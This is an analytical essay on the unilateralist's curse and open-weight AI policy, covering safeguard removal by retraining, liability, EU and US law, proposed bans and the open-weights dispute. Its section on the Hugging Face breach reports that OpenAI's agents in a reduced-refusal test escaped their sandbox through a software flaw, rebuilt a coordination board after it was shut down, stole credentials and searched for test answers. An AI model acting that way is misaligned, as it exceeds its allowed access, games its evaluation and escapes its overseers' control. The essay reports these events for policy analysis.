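Developers who try to make a finished model resist retraining often report that their methods withstand thousands of hostile examples, but when independent teams test them, the best last for only several hundred training steps. Stronger resistance also tends to make the model worse at everything else. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make that retraining laborious. This would discourage casual users more than determined ones, but it could still reduce the number of people who act on a passing enthusiasm.

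### A higher cost of acting

Licences are the weakest of these measures. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it.

Hosting sites have more power because most people look for models in a few places. They can remove files and close accounts, but Casper and colleagues report that sites such as Hugging Face struggle to find the models that break their rules. Tools that infer from the weights which model a file was derived from could help, but they don't identify the person who altered it.

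Liability deters holders less when they are less likely to be caught. If courts catch one offender in ten, a penalty of 10 units amounts to an expected penalty of one unit, and for an untraceable holder the expected penalty is zero. Liability also applies only after the act, so it won't stop someone who sincerely expects to save millions of lives and would accept the penalty.

Developers are easier to sue than unknown holders, but making them liable for what every holder does could discourage them from publishing harmless models too. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour for open weights. A safe harbour usually protects those who meet certain conditions from liability. No study seems to have measured whether liability makes developers or holders more careful.

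### Less harm when somebody acts

Unlike norms, defences can work against hostile holders. Ordinary good security still seems to be enough against most cyberattacks, but biological attacks may be much harder to defend against. Anthropic worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case, as making and distributing Covid vaccines did in the United States.

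In the model, partial defences can increase the expected damage. Suppose that 5,000 holders could each take a step worth −4, and there is a 15% chance that at least one does. The expected damage is about 0.6. If better defences raise the step's value to −2 and holders take this into account, somebody almost certainly goes ahead and the expected damage rises to 2. This assumes that holders' errors in estimating the step's value stay as large as before. If the errors shrink in proportion to the harm, the chance remains 15% and the expected damage halves. It also halves if the holders are reckless and would have acted anyway.

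Good defences are therefore worth building, but announcing that a danger is now smaller may encourage the people whom it used to deter.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act frees open-source developers of general-purpose models from some documentation duties, but not if a model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models have to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights.

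A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, it acknowledges that developers can hardly monitor an open model after release, and asks them to focus on safeguards before release and on warning later users. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Those powers give developers a strong reason to be careful before a release, but restricting a model's access to the market afterwards doesn't affect the copies people already have.

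The United States tests some models before release, but the scheme is voluntary and exempts open models. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that the August guidelines cover only closed American models with the most advanced hacking skills. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) confirms that officials told leading companies about the exemption. The unilateralist's curse gives more reason to test open models than closed ones, because a company can still correct a mistake with a closed model after release.

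Several proposals would make testing compulsory:

- A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also override state AI laws.
- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 counts the release of an open-source system as deployment, so publishing a covered model would trigger its rules. Legisletter's *S. 2938* gives the threshold as 10^26 training operations. A fixed threshold of this kind will miss more dangerous models as training methods improve.
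- The Massachusetts Senate voted to require independent tests of the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The state's House has not agreed, and the provision will lapse unless both chambers pass it by 5 January, as Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains.

Leading companies support mandatory testing. OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory national rules that include evaluation before deployment, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic wants compulsory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says it has never advocated banning open weights.

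Testing before release is the most promising of these legal measures because it happens at the last point when one decision still covers every holder. Its main weakness is that the tester has to anticipate how thousands of people will modify the model. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published tests of a deliberately retrained version before release.

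The rules also have to suit open development. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, observes that many proposals assume a single company controls a product after distribution. In California, open-source developers persuaded lawmakers to change bills based on this mistaken assumption while keeping the bills' safety aims.

### Banning the most dangerous systems

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed going much further. Their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which has not become law, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

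The definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Because of the clause on easy modification, a developer could break the law by publishing the weights of a model that others could readily improve to that level. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has the forbidden traits by the sponsors' own account.

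The new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. It could do that in a company's data centre, but not for copies it can't find.

Reason also reports that in November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would target the most worrying step and leave ordinary models alone. Its scope would be hard to define, because Karpathy's *autoresearch* already lets an agent improve the training of a small model overnight, and few people would want to make that a crime. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* finds broad agreement that systems that can improve themselves need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what it should be.

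Enforcement of a ban on self-improvement would also be uneven. Inspectors could visit a few laboratories and ask cloud companies about very large customers, but a modest run on someone's own machines would look like any other computing. The ban would therefore work best while self-improvement still needs a great deal of hardware.

### When the holders are countries

Bostrom and colleagues warn that where no international law applies, obeying national laws only moves the problem from individual actors to countries, because the country with the most favorable view of an initiative is the most likely to allow it. This is a practical concern for open weights because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin notes. China's 2023 rules for generative AI cover both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues describe them as concerned mostly with content, intellectual property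 and users' rights.

Suppose that ten countries each have a developer ready to publish a model, that the release is worth −1, and that each government decides for its own developer. With the errors assumed throughout, there is an 82% chance that at least one government wrongly allows the release. If compulsory testing halves the typical error, the chance falls to 21%, which is still nine times the 2.3% chance that a single government with the same testing would make the mistake.

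Anthropic accepts that testing would have to be global and include China to be effective. It thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons made with AI may be possible, because China would benefit too. The Sanders–Casar bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements.

An agreement would still need a rule for settling disputes. If each of the ten countries could veto a release, they would almost never allow a harmful one, but at least one of them would wrongly block a release worth +1 about 21% of the time. With a majority vote, both mistakes would be very rare as long as the countries' errors were independent, but the outvoted governments would have to enforce a decision they thought was wrong.

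## Could acting alone do more good than harm?

Much of what people now regard as progress came from people who acted against the wishes of their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, and also that following their principle of conformity throughout history might not have made the world better off. If lone initiatives usually do more good than harm, thousands of holders of these models might serve the world better than a few laboratories.

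One example is Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the people with clearance to read them presumably didn't think a leak would serve the common good. If Ellsberg had followed the result of an imagined vote among everyone able to leak the papers, he would have had to keep quiet.

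Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more spectacular. They add that the imaginary vote could include outsiders, many of whom might have wanted the papers published. But outsiders might not support a holder who wants to start an unsupervised research run. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which most Americans wanted superintelligence to wait for proof of safety.

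The curse can be real even if past mavericks did more good than harm. Earlier scholars may have deferred far too much to authority, in which case a tendency towards rash action brought them closer to the right balance. Since the Enlightenment, science has come to reward originality and being first, so Bostrom and colleagues think the curse may now be more dangerous in science than ever.

Whether deference offsets the curse also depends on the number of actors. Suppose deference lowers everyone's estimates by about 1.1 units, just enough to cancel the curse among five actors whose errors follow a bell curve. Among 5,000 equally deferential actors, there would still be an even chance that at least one takes a step worth −2.5 units. Deference that was strong enough for a small circle of scholars would be far too weak for thousands of model holders.

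### A defence of acting alone

Hornbein (2020), in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that the pressures against acting alone are as strong as ever. People still conform to those around them, stay loyal to their friends and punish dissenters with anything from prison to lost promotions. Finding a better way of doing things is also hard. Hornbein thinks a general principle of conformity would slow progress in most fields, where acting alone does far more good than harm. In fields that need special caution, such as weapons technology, he says people already understand the dangers and altruists acting alone are a minor factor. On this view, anyone who wants to stop an action should point to the specific harm it would do.

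The formula gives the chance that somebody takes a harmful step, but it doesn't show whether a particular step is harmful.

Hornbein's historical examples are less convincing. Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman defied people who did not share their aims, whereas the curse concerns people who want the same outcome and disagree about how to reach it. Ignaz Semmelweis wanted doctors to wash their hands, which any hospital could have tried and then abandoned. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false, helped to avoid an irreversible step rather than take one.

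Well-meaning people have also taken risks with weapons technology, as the *Progressive* did when it published how the hydrogen bomb works. The dangers of AI are less widely understood than those of the bomb, and experts' estimates of them differ enormously. Most of the pressures Hornbein lists also work best on identifiable people with an employer and a reputation, so an anonymous holder has little to fear from them.

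One reader of the essay replied that acting alone may be "good until it suddenly isn't", because technology is entering a new phase. Another objected that people in every age could have said the same. A third answered that if the machine gun's inventor had held back, somebody else would have invented it slightly later, but some future inventions could end human history. If that is right, a long record of beneficial initiatives is poor evidence that the next one will be beneficial.

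### Mistakes that institutions catch later

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks that existing institutions already deal with the curse in many situations. For example, a researcher who finds a promising molecule in a computer search for malaria drugs should pass it on even if it may have side effects, because the later stages of testing exist to find them. Similarly, most unusual business ideas fail, but society gains from having entrepreneurs who try them. Armstrong also doubts that a single city would start cooling the planet against everyone else's wishes, since countries usually settle such matters through long negotiations in which they share their estimates.

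Later checks can make up for many rash attempts if they are good enough. Among 5,000 naive holders, about seven will approve of an initiative worth −3. The chance that at least one attempt gets through is 6.5% if a later stage independently catches 99% of attempts, but 97% if it catches only half.

The best answer to Armstrong comes from his own article, where he lists three situations in which the curse still matters: small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. One of his examples is leaded petrol, which governments in the 1920s were not equipped to stop. He says future AI, though not the AI of 2016, belongs in all three categories. Governments have since begun to regulate AI, but a new training method still doesn't have to pass any trial before somebody posts it online.

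Armstrong also thinks that small companies need to worry less than large ones, because governments can more easily use regulation to remove a small company's products afterwards. This does not hold for open weights, because neither a small company nor a large one can recall them after release.

### When a few can say no

Bostrom and colleagues propose that groups decide together, not that AI be kept in a few hands. A majority vote among 5,000 people with independent errors would be far more reliable than the judgment of one laboratory. Concentration also creates the opposite problem if anyone in a small group can block a step. *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* (Davis, 2020) applies this to censorship. If any one of several forum moderators can delete a post, for example, the most easily alarmed moderator will delete good posts.

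Closed laboratories do not automatically have a veto. If five companies sell similar models, a customer refused by one can try the other four. But all five might refuse because they have similar safety rules or a shared commercial interest, for example. A customer may also need consent from several parties at once, such as the developer, its government and a cloud provider. If a use is worth +1 and these three judge it with the usual errors, at least one will wrongly refuse 40% of the time. If one of them also counts a private loss of 1 against the use, perhaps because the customer is a competitor, the figure rises to 65%. Better evidence about the common good would not remove that private loss.

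In June 2026 an order from one government led to two models being switched off worldwide. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone. The company understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says the demonstration it reviewed found only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

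Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the government feared hostile users would bypass the safeguards. The government first let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide on 30 June. Outsiders can't tell whether the block was a mistake, because Anthropic has an interest in playing down the danger and the government's evidence is not public. Anthropic still thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

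*Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, argues that restricting a model does not contain its capabilities. Anthropic had at first given Mythos only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding software flaws. Within weeks, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle reported comparable results from older open-weight models on the same code, though their task may have been easier because Anthropic had already shown that the code contained flaws. The institute adds that the shutdown helped Chinese developers such as Zhipu (also called Z.ai), which released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the next day.

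If other models could do the same things, the block achieved little and deprived people of a useful product. But it ended after 18 days, and a government can lift a mistaken block, whereas a developer cannot take back a model it should not have published.

### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026 Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the US government considered action against Chinese developers. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not signed it that day (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

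The letter concedes that developers lose control of weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. It argues that defenders nevertheless need models about as capable as attackers' models, and that many people examining a model will find and repair more weaknesses than its developer could alone. Closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If everyone relies on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure, and a few providers control a critical technology.

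The signatories offer no measurements. They rely on the history of open-source software, in which public scrutiny has made many programs more secure. The comparison is imperfect because people who want to be safe install the repaired version of a program, while an attacker who has downloaded a model has no reason to install better safeguards.

Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He also opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese models, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing AI. But he thought wide access was at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His main example was biology, where defences against a new virus take a long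 time to deliver.

Amodei wants tests before release to determine how dangerous a model is, and he mentions research on modular training, which might make open weights safer. Testers can measure how much a model helps an attacker with a particular task, but they can't easily measure what thousands of defenders, students and small companies will do with it over several years. A decision based only on such tests would probably undervalue open weights.

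Both sides have commercial interests. Many signatories sell chips, computing or products built on open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Axios reports that David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business.

Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, perhaps after training it in secret, and use it for permanent military superiority or repression. This gives some support to the letter's warning about concentration. Neither restricting open weights nor publishing the best models would prevent that outcome. Restrictions could leave other countries with fewer capable models of their own, and the same government could download any published model.

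### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks before the letter appeared. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the agents entered through a malicious dataset, took several credentials and moved between internal systems over a weekend. At that point the company did not know which model had attacked it.

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its part on 21 July. It had been testing the models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills, with their refusals reduced to measure their capabilities. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models got out through an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied software packages, and then searched Hugging Face for the test answers.

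OpenAI missed a warning before its agents breached Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company discovered in early July that its agents were exploiting Artifactory and coordinating through a message board. It fixed the flaw by 6 July and resumed training, but two days later the agents rebuilt the board by a different method. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). OpenAI connected the attack with its own test only after contacting Hugging Face about exposed credentials.

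Hugging Face's investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. They first tried closed models, but safeguards blocked their requests because the requests contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. OpenAI's account confirms that Hugging Face used open models, but doesn't confirm that closed models had refused. Forlini, drawing on Hugging Face's later report, identifies the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

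The letter's supporters can fairly cite this breach. A leading closed-model laboratory caused it and failed to contain its models after an earlier escape, while the victim depended on an open model to investigate it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". His company's business is built on open models, but it also wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures" on closed models.

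A closed laboratory could have solved part of the problem by approving trusted defenders in advance, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face such access afterwards. But using GLM-5.2 also kept the attack data and stolen credentials on Hugging Face's own systems, which approved access to a closed model would not have done.

The breach also shows why the number of holders matters. OpenAI has a security team and still lost control of a test. If each organisation running such tests had a 1% chance per year of a similar escape, five organisations would together have about one escape every 20 years, and 5,000 would have about one a week.

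The breach was not an example of the unilateralist's curse, since nobody at OpenAI chose to attack and Hugging Face could repair the damage. It doesn't settle whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face, but the R Street Institute reports that within weeks of its release, hackers on Russian-language sites were discussing how to remove its safeguards. It is also unclear how capable an open model has to be to help defenders. GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse an attack by stronger models, so defenders may get some of the benefit of openness from models too weak to be very dangerous.

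### What would decide between the views

Suppose good initiatives are worth +1, bad ones are worth −1 or −3, and all actors are naive. If one approval is enough, five laboratories will almost never miss a good initiative they have thought of. The case for 5,000 holders therefore depends on the holders having good ideas that the laboratories would never have. The table shows the share of initiatives that must be good for the 5,000 holders to do better than the five laboratories.

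| Share of the holders' ideas that the laboratories also have | Bad initiatives worth −1 | Bad initiatives worth −3 |
|---|---|---|
| All | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Half | 59% | 86% |
| One in ten | 51% | 77% |

If the laboratories have half of the ideas and the bad ones do as much harm as the good ones do good, only a modest majority of the holders' ideas must be good for acting alone to do more good than harm. That is plausible for most uses of AI, such as new products or teaching tools. If the bad ideas do three times as much harm as the good ones do good, about six in seven must be good. Nobody has counted good and bad initiatives in AI research, and we can't get the figure from the history of science unless somebody counts the failures as carefully as the successes.

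The required share falls steeply if people can undo mistakes. If somebody stops every bad step after it has done a tenth of its harm, and actors judge the steps as before, the 59% in the table falls to 12%. This favours letting many people experiment with products that a company can withdraw or runs that somebody can switch off. It does not help with a published training method, which nobody can withdraw. People can also reverse a mistaken refusal, but they may never recover the benefits lost in the meantime.

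Whether many helpful actors can offset one harmful act depends on how the defence works. Suppose 1,000 defenders search for a flaw in widely used software, and each has a 0.5% chance of finding it before an attacker exploits it. If one discovery leads to a repair that protects everyone, the attacker succeeds only 0.7% of the time. But if 1,000 organisations must each protect themselves, and each has a 0.5% chance of failing, the attacker finds at least one victim 99.3% of the time. Computer security involves both problems, because one person can write a repair but every organisation has to install it.

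If a new virus appeared, thousands of well-meaning people with capable models might design a vaccine sooner than one laboratory would. Factories would still have to make the vaccine and clinics would still have to deliver it, and more copies of a model would probably speed up those steps much less.
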